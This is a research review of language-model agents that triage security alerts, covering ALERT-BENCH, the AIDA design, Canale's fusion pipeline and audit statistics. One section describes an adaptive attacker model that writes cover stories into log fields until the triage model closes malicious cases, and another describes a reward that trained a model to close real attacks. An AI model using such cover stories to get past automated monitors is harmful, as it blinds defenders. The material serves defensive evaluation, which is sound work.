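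The approaches often missed different alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, all five approaches missed 26 and all five caught 32, so the verdict on the other 167 depended on how the agent investigated. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would have caught 199 of the attack alerts, but it would also have escalated 143 benign alerts and required five investigations per alert.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so it was an old model for a paper from October 2026. It received 0.338 of the available credit in ExCyTIn-Bench, compared with 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. A current model would probably miss fewer attack alerts with the same five approaches, but Tsegai and colleagues tested them only on GPT-4.1.

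### Empty searches and second thoughts

The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that the alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Of the 602 wrongful closures across the five approaches, 211 followed an investigation that found no records.

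An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have chosen the wrong username or too short a period. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched widely enough to justify closing the alert.

Empty searches may not have caused all of these errors, because alerts with little related activity could also be harder to judge. Tsegai and colleagues use benign alerts as a control, noting that empty searches hardly affected the verdicts on them. But the agents closed at least 93% of benign alerts anyway, which left little room for an effect to show. A stronger test would hide the search results for attack alerts that an agent had judged correctly and see whether the agent changed its verdict.

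If the habit is real, an attacker could exploit it by using a new address for each step, so that a search for any one address returns little. Tsegai and colleagues did not test this.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a closed alert may never be looked at again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

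Having the model check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the review had found no new record, so the model had only reinterpreted what it already knew. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 before the checking questions to 67 after them. A SOC that adds a "check your answer" step as a safeguard could therefore miss attacks that the model had initially caught.

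### AIDA: an investigator, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed their own system, AIDA, to avoid these errors. It divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model:

1. The Strategist decides what to look up. A separate program runs the searches and adds every result, including the empty ones, to a record that nobody can overwrite. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to propose a verdict and cite its evidence.
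2. The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. It cannot run searches itself.
3. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection, then either decides or names the missing evidence and sends the case back. There can be three rounds in all.

This approach has a stricter standard for closing an alert than the others. The Judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause, or if the investigation was thorough enough and the alert itself shows no sign of an attack. A search that finds nothing is not enough on its own. To escalate, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity.

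In one case, the Strategist proposed with 95% confidence that seven successful logins to the same mail account within three minutes were an attack. The Adversary's counterargument was that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. However, an intruder using a stolen password from an internal machine could leave the same traces. All 433 alerts for successful mail logins in the sample were benign, so the benchmark cannot show whether AIDA would catch such an intruder.

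AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. That rate would probably be higher on alerts as varied as NCSA's, because three rules accounted for 96% of the benign alerts in ALERT-BENCH. In total, AIDA escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the sample. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

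### Which part of AIDA helped

The Challenger and the Judge, the most distinctive parts of the design, reduced benign escalations from 43 to 12 in the main test, but they do not explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a benign alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. The Strategist had therefore already proposed escalating all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA caught. The Judge never sent a case back for more evidence.

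A smaller test by Tsegai and colleagues, on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, suggests the same conclusion. They removed one or both of the later roles and compared the results.

| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
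| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system missed as many attack alerts as the Strategist did alone and used more than five times as many tokens. Only removing the Judge had a statistically significant effect on the overall score.

The Strategist works much like ReAct, with the same model and searches, yet it missed far fewer attacks. Its instructions may explain much of the difference. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision and tell the model to try other searches if the first ones find little. They add that for a scan, the alert text may be the only sign of an attack, and that a lack of related events does not make the alert benign. Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions for AIDA's roles on 170 other alerts from the same recording. The paper includes these instructions but not those for the five simpler approaches. Running ReAct with the Strategist's instructions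 would show how much of the gain comes from the wording.

The same instructions could also be a weakness. They tell the model to escalate when the alert contains the fingerprint of an attack tool, such as a scanner's name in the browser-name field, but an attacker can easily change that field. The recorded attacker was not trying to deceive an AI system.

AIDA's performance also depended on the model. It did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With Gemma 4 31B, it caught every attack alert, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were benign. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 9% of the attack alerts.

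### Two rule numbers that beat the agents

Tsegai and colleagues list how many attack and benign alerts each Wazuh rule produced in their sample.

| Rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 31101: web server returned a 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| 31151: repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| 86601: Suricata saw an encrypted connection being set up | 3 | 273 |
| 9701: successful login to the mail server | 0 | 433 |
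| 20101: general alert from an intrusion detector | 0 | 275 |
| 52507: update of the antivirus database | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two rules for web-server errors account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter could therefore escalate every alert from these two rules and close all the others without investigation.

| System | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated | Share escalated | F1 score |
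|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 1 | 10.8% | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 12 | 18.4% | 0.958 |
| The two rule numbers | 2.2% | 0 | 17.6% | 0.989 |

The filter beats AIDA on every measure in the table, including escalating slightly fewer alerts, which is an advantage here. The comparison is unfair to the agents because choosing the filter's two rules requires labels the agents never saw, and the filter's score comes from the same alerts that revealed the pattern. An agent in ALERT-BENCH judges each alert from scratch and cannot learn from earlier ones.

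Tsegai and colleagues could easily have run a fairer version. They had 170 labelled development alerts from the same recording, separate from the test sample, and could have used them to choose the rules before scoring the filter on the 1,247 test alerts. They would very likely have picked the same two rules.

The filter shows that a system can get a nearly perfect score on this sample without investigating anything. AIDA's 0.958 is therefore weak evidence that it investigates well, which the benchmark was meant to measure. AIDA may not have used the shortcut, and its searches and arguments may have been sound. The filter also might not work on another network, where broken links or search-engine crawlers could trigger the same two rules thousands of times a day. The five simpler approaches look no better, because they missed at least 40% of attack alerts that shared a conspicuous feature.

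The paper only partly addresses the problem. Tsegai and colleagues mentioned that the attack alerts were concentrated in two web-server rules. They left out trained classifiers because these need labelled examples from the same network. They did not report how well the rule number alone would identify attacks, although simple baselines have exposed similar shortcuts in other security research.

The paper also reports a test of AIDA on a second AIT recording, which has a wider range of attack steps, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of 317 benign ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts the true miss rate could be as high as 25%, and the paper does not break this sample down by rule.

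The one miss shows a limit of the design. The Strategist searched for a web address that the scanner had requested only once, so the search returned just the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

### Baselines that need no labels

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that a SOC could use without labels. They rank alerts by simple statistics, such as the rule's severity, the number of alerts on the same machine at around the same time, or the number of different rules that fired there. One of the paper's eight datasets consists of 23,116 Wazuh alerts from the same recording that ALERT-BENCH uses.

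They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen benign one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking by severity scored 0.99 on these alerts, and both counting methods scored 1.00 after rounding. Ranking rare alert types first scored close to 0, presumably because the scans had made attack alerts so common.

These scores do not carry over directly to ALERT-BENCH, whose sample also includes Suricata alerts. Ranking Suricata alerts from the same recording by severity scored only 0.81. The counting methods also used alerts that arrived shortly after the one being ranked, so a SOC would have to wait before applying them. It would also have to choose a cut-off for any ranking. Still, the results suggest that the attack in this recording was noisy enough to find without a language model or advance knowledge of the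 two rule numbers.

Uetz and colleagues argue that more expensive systems should have to beat such methods to justify their cost. Their software, which combines five of these statistics, processed 413 alerts a second on a single processor thread. AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents with GPT-4.1. At that price, handling the 13,800 alerts left at NCSA after automatic blocking would cost roughly $1,500 a day.

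### Mostly scans, and only one intrusion

Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 223 came from scanning, in which the attacker guessed at the names of web pages, looked for weaknesses in WordPress (software for running websites) and checked which services were running. The other two came from a later step, in which the attacker gained administrator rights.

Many SOCs would probably close most alerts about scans, or block the source automatically, as NCSA did with the failed attempts that made up over a quarter of its alerts. ALERT-BENCH counts closing such an alert as missing an attack. Some of the agents' closures might have been reasonable in a centre with that policy. However, these scans did lead to a real intrusion, and following one up could have stopped it early.

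The two alerts about administrator rights matter much more than the scans, but they barely affect recall. A system that caught every scan and missed both of these alerts would still have a recall of 99.1%. AIDA caught one of the two, and the two-rule filter caught neither.

All 225 alerts also belong to the same simulated intrusion. Tsegai and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if the alerts were independent, so the uncertainty about how AIDA would handle a different attacker is much larger than the published margins. None of the systems missed the attack entirely. Even Chain-of-Verification, which missed 70% of the alerts, left 67 of them in the queue.

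## November 2026: counting the attacks a whole pipeline loses

The main sample in ALERT-BENCH contains only one intrusion, so it cannot show how often triage removes an attack from the queue altogether. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published in November 2026, simulated hundreds of attacks on a technology company and followed each one from the logs to the analysts' queue.

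Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 23 services, and its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, such as an account appearing in two distant cities within minutes, or an engineer taking emergency access when there is no emergency. It also includes legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups and real emergencies.

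### Ten false positives a day

Detection rules and models of normal behaviour first turn log events into signals. A fusion stage then combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight $w$ raises the score to

$$r' = 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a risk of 0.8, and a third with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. The fusion stage raises an alert at a risk of 0.7, provided that two different rules contributed or one signal weighs at least 0.5. The weight depends on the detector's score $s$ and on how many times a day, $f$, the same rule fires:

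$$w=\frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of almost 0.9 if its rule rarely fires, but only 0.09 if the rule fires 90 times a day. In the version Canale recommends, each signal also adds 40% of its weight to whatever is linked to it, such as the owner of a suspicious laptop, so one attack often raises several alerts.

Canale's main measure is recall within ten false positives a day. Canale ranks all alerts by score and counts the attacks with at least one alert above the point where false positives reach ten a day. Simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day, and within the limit of ten they found none. The best fusion method found 71% within the limit. It used rules with the kind of exceptions for known harmless activity that a SOC adds over time.

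The measure slightly overstates performance, because it uses the correct answers to choose the cut-off. When Canale fixed the cut-off on three simulated runs and applied it to seven others, recall stayed at 71%, but false positives averaged 10.9 a day and exceeded ten in three of the seven runs. Growth is a bigger problem. When the number of people and the volume of traffic both increased tenfold, a similar fusion method's recall within the limit fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much noise for each attack.

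### What the unrestricted models removed

Canale next used a language model to judge every alert from a simpler fusion method that did not spread risk between linked people, devices and services. The model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual hours. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed any alert that the model labelled "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

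The test used two Google models: Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, which is small and cheap, and Gemini 4, set to low reasoning effort. The run contained 73 attacks, and fusion, which ran before either model, detected 39 of them.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – |
| flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
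| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without limits, both models removed about 90% of the false positives, which is what a SOC would buy them for. They also lost 12 (31%) and 17 (44%) of the 39 detected attacks. Even with a sample this small, those rates are far too high for a system that closes alerts on its own.

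A pipeline can lose fewer attacks even when its model wrongly closes more alerts. When severe signals went straight to analysts, Gemini 4 wrongly closed one more alert than before, but the pipeline lost three fewer attacks because some attacks now had an alert that the model could not close. A test that counted only wrongful closures would have rated this arrangement slightly worse.

Both models cited only events that were in their input, so these were errors of judgement. Rerunning flash-lite would not have helped, since it gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts in a second run.

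Under the limits in the table, the model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. The limits prevented 14 of flash-lite's 31 wrongful closures and recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

### Cover stories

An attacker can make these errors more likely, but fixed instructions planted in the logs hardly worked. When Canale compared the same cases with and without the instructions, flash-lite closed one case because of them and Gemini 4 closed none. Pandey and Bhujang had found much the same with direct commands.

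Canale then tried an adaptive attacker. Another copy of flash-lite wrote text for fields that a real attacker would control, such as a program name, a command line or the stated reason for emergency access. After each attempt, it received only the verdict and could try again. An attempt succeeded if the model closed the case.

| | flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a field the attacker could write | 46 | 28 |
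| Closed before the attacker added anything | 19 | 4 |
| Cases attacked | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
| Closed after four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Closed after eight tries | 56% | not tested |
| Closed with the limits in place | 30% (eight tries) | 8% (four tries) |

The successful texts were cover stories that gave an innocent reason for the activity, such as an approved debugging session, a routine health check or a maintenance ticket. They contained no instructions to the model, so telling it to treat every field as data offers little protection against them. A false reason for emergency access is data, entered in the same field that honest engineers use.

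A fixed rule can check such a story against other records. One of Canale's detection rules flags emergency access with no matching call-out in the previous hour, whatever is written in the reason field. A SOC could check ticket numbers against its ticketing system in the same way.

About 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4 backfired by leading the model to call the case malicious, so an attacker who experimented on a live system would attract attention. But 22% and 17% of the attacks worked at the first try, before the attacker had seen any verdict. Cover stories also carried over to other models, so an intruder could practise on a different model. When Canale replayed the texts against a small model that the attacker had never queried, the model closed 11 of 34 cases if the attacker could pick the best text, compared with 5 when there was no added text.

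The 17% result for Gemini 4 is uncertain because it represents only four cases and the model does not always give the same verdict on the same evidence. It might have closed some of those cases on a second reading anyway. But the attacker was a much weaker model than its target and had only four tries, and a stronger attacker would probably do better.

### A policy that decides first

The design that Canale recommends restricts the model before it reads anything:

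1. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to analysts.
2. The fusion stage combines the other signals, spreading risk between linked people, devices and services.
3. A deterministic policy sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more to analysts without asking the model.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts and can close one only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

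Canale tested the design on three simulated runs of two days each, then generated three fresh ones after fixing every setting.

| | First three runs | Three fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Reached analysts whatever the model said | 102 | 105 |
| Depended on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day, before and after the model | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

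The fresh runs are the better guide because the results of the first three runs had informed the design. In the fresh runs, the pipeline lost 3% of the attacks it had detected, compared with 31% for Gemini 4 without limits. Even zero losses out of 25 would be compatible with a true loss rate of around 10%.

In the first three runs, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 (28%) of the 395 attack alerts it judged. These errors did not cause the pipeline to lose any attacks, because at least one other alert from each attack stayed in the queue.

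Canale gives the policy much of the credit, but the published breakdown suggests that the fusion stage contributed more. With the improved fusion and no limits, Gemini 4 would have lost only about four attacks in the first three runs. The limits prevented those losses but added 2.5 false positives a day. On one run, replacing the simpler fusion with the improved one raised the share of all attacks that reached analysts through Gemini 4 from 37% to 67%, without changing the number of false positives.

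The policy is valuable mainly because it limits how many attacks a model can lose. A model that closed everything it was allowed to close could have lost at most 25 of the 127 detected attacks, however poor its reasoning or convincing the attacker's story. One poorly trained small model lost 15 of those 25. It attached a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, so the confidence requirement never stopped it and only the policy limited its losses.

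The adaptive attacker had little success against the full design. Eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field the attacker could write to. Gemini 4 closed one of these without any added text when Canale scored it again, which left seven for the attacker to try. The attacker got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert in two of them, but both had another alert that the attacker could not write to. Seven attacks are too few to show that the design is safe, and unlike a real attacker, this one could not choose a different kind of attack.

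An attacker might also try to lower the risk score. Rules that fire often count for less, so extra firings weaken a rule's signals. When Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulation, the simpler fusion method's recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An attacker might achieve something similar by deliberately setting off a rule with harmless activity, although Canale did not test this and the first few alerts could expose the attacker.

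### Attacks that the rules were not tuned for

Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types (the familiar types) before tuning the detection rules and the other ten (the held-out types) afterwards. In the first three runs, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the held-out types (17%). In the fresh runs, the rates were 84% and 19%. Most attacks of the held-out types never raised an alert, so better triage could not have caught them.

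Part of this gap probably arises because the held-out attacks are harder to detect, not because they are new. The familiar group includes all eight types of attack on running software containers, which simple signatures catch easily. The held-out group includes three kinds of bulk data copying that show up only as an unusual volume in a single log, which the pipeline had no detector for. Excluding the 27 attacks of these three kinds raises the detection rate for the held-out group to 26% (14 of 54), which is still very low. A fairer comparison would choose the held-out types at random and repeat the test with different choices.

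After seeing the gap, Canale added a detector that compares each data volume with the usual volume at that hour of the day. It found 17 of the 27 missed attacks, but Canale had built it with these attacks in mind, so the result is not evidence that it would find an unfamiliar one.

### A reward that favours closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to take over the triage. It first learned from correct answers, which is supervised training. Canale then applied reinforcement learning, with this score for each verdict:

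| Verdict | Alert comes from an attack | Alert is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign, which closes the alert | −1 | +1 |

There were also smaller terms for citing the right evidence, which the following calculation leaves out. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert comes from an attack. The average scores are

$$\text{close: } (1-p)-p=1-2p$$

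$$\text{review: } 0.5p+0\,(1-p)=0.5p$$

$$\text{malicious: } p-0.5(1-p)=1.5p-0.5$$

Closing scores better than review when

$$1-2p>0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p<0.4$$

When $p$ is below 0.4, closing also scores better than "malicious". A model that maximised this reward would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. It would send an alert for review only when $p$ was between 0.4 and 0.5.

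The threshold is so high because the reward makes a missed attack only slightly worse than an unnecessary review. Closing an alert scores 1.5 points less than asking for review if the alert is an attack, and 1 point more if it is not. Tsegai and colleagues, by contrast, told AIDA's Judge that missing an attack is substantially worse than escalating a harmless event. To lower Canale's threshold to 1%, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be about 98 points instead of 1.

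Canale left the ten later attack types out of training to see how training affected the triage of unfamiliar attacks. Four of those types raised a total of 83 alerts that reached triage.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Held-out attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
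| One pass, then reinforcement learning (three runs) | 14% to 34% | 57% to 86% | 94% to 99% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| The same, with a penalty of 5 for closing an attack (two runs) | 14% and 18% | 43% and 70% | 96% |

All six reinforcement learning runs closed more attack alerts of both kinds than the model they started from. The reward would be expected to have this effect, especially if the model assigned unfamiliar attacks a lower probability of being real. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the model always stated a confidence of 0.9, which doesn't reveal the $p$ it was acting on.

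Raising the penalty to 5 should have lowered the threshold to about 15% and reduced the closures. With one random seed, the share of held-out attack alerts that the model closed fell from 57% to 43%, but with another it rose from 68% to 70%. The training method may explain why the penalty did so little. The model answers each alert eight times, and the method subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the spread. If the model closes a real attack in one answer and requests review in the other seven, the closure gets a rescaled score of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty changes the rescaled scores only when the eight answers have at least three different scores.

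When Canale included every attack type in training, however, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, though in a single run. The reward may pull a model towards a certain rate of closing, whether it starts above or below that rate. Of the 83 held-out alerts, 56 came from one type of attack, emergency access without an emergency, so the large increases mostly concern that type.

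For a SOC that wants to train its own model, the second supervised pass looks like the safer choice. It cut wrongful closures by almost two-thirds on the held-out types and still removed 89% of the false positives. In the full pipeline, the model trained this way lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on it, but left 10.2 false positives a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

A specialised model's lead on known attacks is a poor guide to how it will treat new ones. In *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, the security vendor CrowdStrike reports that a fine-tuned open model beat much larger general-purpose ones at triaging Windows endpoint detections, allowing it to close more benign alerts automatically. Canale's small model had the same advantage on familiar attacks, where it wrongly closed 16% of attack alerts and flash-lite closed 45%. On the held-out types, flash-lite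 closed 54%, while the small model closed between 13% and 86% depending on how Canale had trained it.

### From the simulation to real logs

The simulation favours the pipeline in several ways. Every system keeps complete logs, and reliable tables show which device belongs to whom. Without the device table, the simpler fusion method raised 64% more false positives.

Attacks are also unrealistically common in the simulation, at about 49 a day in a company of 200 people. With Gemini 4, analysts would open about 91 case files a day, only five of which contain no attack. In a real company almost all of them would be false alarms, and the several alerts that the fusion stage raises per incident would become a burden. Canale suggests merging related alerts into one incident. If a SOC did this before triage, however, a single wrongful closure could lose the whole attack, and the SOC would no longer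 have the redundancy that kept so many attacks from being missed in the simulation.

Canale ran the detection and fusion stages, without the language model, on two sets of real logs. The larger set comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and contains 1.05 billion login records over 58 days, including break-ins by a hired test team. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, the methods produced only one useful alert, which covered 19 of the 169 recorded break-in events. The logs came from a single source, so the fusion stage had little to combine, and the break-ins looked like the millions of ordinary cases of users logging in to a machine for the first time.

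The other dataset records activity on one computer during a DARPA exercise. Fusion detected all three labelled attacks about two minutes after they began, but with 109 false positives a day. When limited to at most ten false positives a day, no method detected any of the attacks. The simulated results therefore show how triage can lose attacks that a good detection stage has found, but they can't be used to predict how many attacks a real SOC would catch.

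### Three methods that choose different alerts

Unlike Canale, Ghifiardi and Rachman had real alerts, each with an analyst's verdict. The 74,909 alerts came from an Indonesian telecommunications company. Also in November 2026, they compared three learned methods under limited analyst capacity. The first was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The second, an isolation forest, looks for alerts that are easy to separate from the rest. The third, an autoencoder, learns to reproduce benign alerts and flags any alert it reproduces badly.

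Benign alerts were allowed to make up at most 10% of the alerts a method escalated. The alerts were grouped so that all those in a group had identical features, which gave 503 groups, and each method escalated the 32 it ranked highest. All three methods were well under the limit, with benign shares of 0% for the learned policy, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest.

Unlike Canale's measure, this limit does not account for missed attacks. When the isolation forest escalated 10,487 alerts, 96% of them were threats, but these made up only 26% of all the threats in the data. The labels do not show which alerts belong to the same attack, so nobody can work out how many attacks the other 74% represent.

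The three methods favoured different alerts. Two random choices of 32 groups out of 503 would share two groups on average. The isolation forest and the autoencoder shared none, and the isolation forest and the learned policy shared an average of 0.2 over five training runs. The learned policy and the autoencoder shared about five, more than expected by chance. Random choices would share no groups about 11% of the time, so a single overlap of zero is not remarkable. The low overlap between the isolation forest and the autoencoder is clearer with 100 groups each, where they shared about five and random choices would share 20.

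Ghifiardi and Rachman call this "coverage insurance" and argue that evading one method does not mean evading another. That is plausible, but they did not test it against an attacker, and methods can also disagree because one of them is poor. Judged alert by alert, the learned policy separated threats from benign alerts no better than chance. Only 29% of the alerts that it alone selected were threats, compared with half of all alerts in the data set, so random selection would have done better. Combining methods protects a SOC only if the extra alerts each method selects are worth reading.

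The isolation forest and the autoencoder also failed when Ghifiardi and Rachman applied them unchanged to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. About 62% of the alerts the models selected were threats, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts. The agency's SIEM recorded different fields, and the substitutes the researchers chose had different meanings.

*CT0* (2026) used a learned model to rank 1.59 million alerts from the public AIT-ADS collection, and analysts could review a quarter of the resulting groups each hour. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the groups that came from attacks, compared with 42.4% for ranking by simple counts and about 25% expected from a random quarter. The model received only the alerts' signatures and rough counts, so the result is stronger evidence about those inputs than about learned ranking in general.

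Ghifiardi and Rachman also gave three analysts the same 2,000 unranked alerts, with the earlier verdicts removed. The analysts escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of the alerts, and caught 99.9%, 25% and 5% of those previously judged to be threats. They agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance. Canale counts an attack as saved if one of its alerts reaches the queue, but whether anyone recognises the attack could depend heavily on who opens the alert.

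## The evidence needed before a system may close alerts, as of December 2026

A SOC can try to show that one version of a triage system may close certain kinds of alert on the SOC's own network, for a limited time and under stated conditions, but no test can show that a triage model is safe everywhere.

### A claim small enough to test

Suppose a centre receives 2,000 alerts a day. Half come from 12 detection rules that mostly fire on harmless activity on staff laptops, and the centre wants a language-model agent to close these. A deterministic policy keeps the agent away from all other alerts, and from any alert whose laptop or user has another alert waiting. The centre claims that for the next 90 days:

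1. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the agent's closures will be wrongful.
2. The agent will lose fewer than 5% of the attacks that raise only alerts it may close.
3. Staff can withdraw the agent within 15 minutes and carry on working.

The claim lapses early if the model, the rules or the logs change. The centre is hypothetical, and its limits are a matter of choice. The first limit, 1 wrongful closure in 10,000, is looser than it sounds, because at 1,000 closures a day it would allow about 36 wrongful closures a year.

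The choice of rules needs care too. Even an alert about a well-known program can be unsafe to close. In 2023, attackers got malicious code into official versions of 3CX's phone software. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses that breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Passing result in this example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
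| Replay of past alerts | The agent escalates every alert from confirmed incidents | Gross faults, before anyone relies on the agent | Whether it would catch attacks that analysts missed |
| Silent running | 30 days on live alerts with no serious fault | How the agent copes with current logs and volumes | How analysts will behave once they depend on it |
| Audits of closed alerts | 30,000 audits, no attack found | How often closures go wrong | Whether the agent would recognise a rare attack |
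| Planted attacks | 59 attacks, none lost | Whether it recognises attacks like these | How it handles attacks the testers did not think of |
| Adaptive red-teaming | No attack lost in ten working days | Weaknesses, and the effort needed to find them | A failure rate against real attackers |
| Tests after changes | No attack among the alerts that only the new version closes | Whether an update made known cases worse | New failures outside the test cases |
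| Withdrawal drill | Automatic closing stops within 15 minutes | Whether staff can stop the agent and cope without it | Whether anyone will notice that they should |

### Replay and silent running

Replay is the easiest test to run. The centre runs old alerts through the agent and looks first at those from confirmed incidents. If the agent closes any of them, the centre has found an important failure in an afternoon. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the labels on the remaining alerts are analysts' past decisions, including their mistakes. The centre should also score a simple filter on the same alerts, in case the rule number alone predicts most of the labels.

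In silent running, the agent judges live alerts while analysts work as usual without seeing its verdicts. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley, an incident responder who teaches for the security training organisation SANS Institute, recommends running a system in parallel long enough to see where it drifts. A month of this would expose missing log fields, slow searches and a closing rate far from what the centre expected.

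It would also produce about 30,000 verdicts. The most useful are those where the agent would have closed an alert that an analyst escalated, and the centre should investigate every one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because analysts usually give an alert only a quick look and a quiet month may contain no attacks.

### How many closed alerts to audit

Once the agent is live, the centre can draw closed alerts at random and investigate them thoroughly. If a share $p$ of all closures is wrongful, the chance that $n$ independent audits find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The audits rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence when that chance falls to 5%:

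$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The same formula works for planted attacks.

| Test with no failures | Highest true failure rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 7 attacks | 35% |
| 25 attacks | 11% |
| 59 attacks | 5% |
| 9,000 audited closures | 1 in 3,000 |
| 30,000 audited closures | 1 in 10,000 |

The rows for 25 and 7 attacks match the sample sizes in two of Canale's best results. No attacks were lost among the 25 that depended on the model or the seven that an adaptive attacker could try.

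At ten minutes each, 30,000 audits take 5,000 hours. The ten-minute figure comes from SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), and a real audit could easily take longer. If the centre audits 100 closures a day, the work takes about two analysts 300 days. Reading the other 900 closures each day would take about 19 analysts, and the agent saves that work, so the audit is practical. After 90 days, however, it supports a limit of only 1 in 3,000. The centre could start with that looser limit and tighten it as clean audits accumulate, or, before going live, audit the alerts the agent would have closed during the silent month.

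A small centre cannot gather this evidence alone. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey report from Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day. A centre of that size would need 300 days even if the agent closed every alert and analysts audited every closure, and auditing them all would defeat the purpose of automating triage. It could pool audits with other customers of the same product, but would then have to show that its network resembles theirs.

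The 30,000 figure also assumes that the audits find no wrongful closures and that auditors never make mistakes. If the audits find one wrongful closure, the required sample rises to about 47,400. The centre has to fix the sample size and the number of failures it will accept beforehand, because auditing until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

Auditors' mistakes also increase the number of audits needed. If auditors caught only the same share of wrongly cleared attacks as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial, the centre would need about 55,500 audits if they could see the agent's verdict and 36,100 if they could not.

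The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that live scans found endpoint security tools had already marked 51% of infected machines as mitigated. Even a careful auditor who reads only the tool's record of such a machine would probably agree that the alert was harmless. The centre should therefore examine the machine itself for at least part of the sample.

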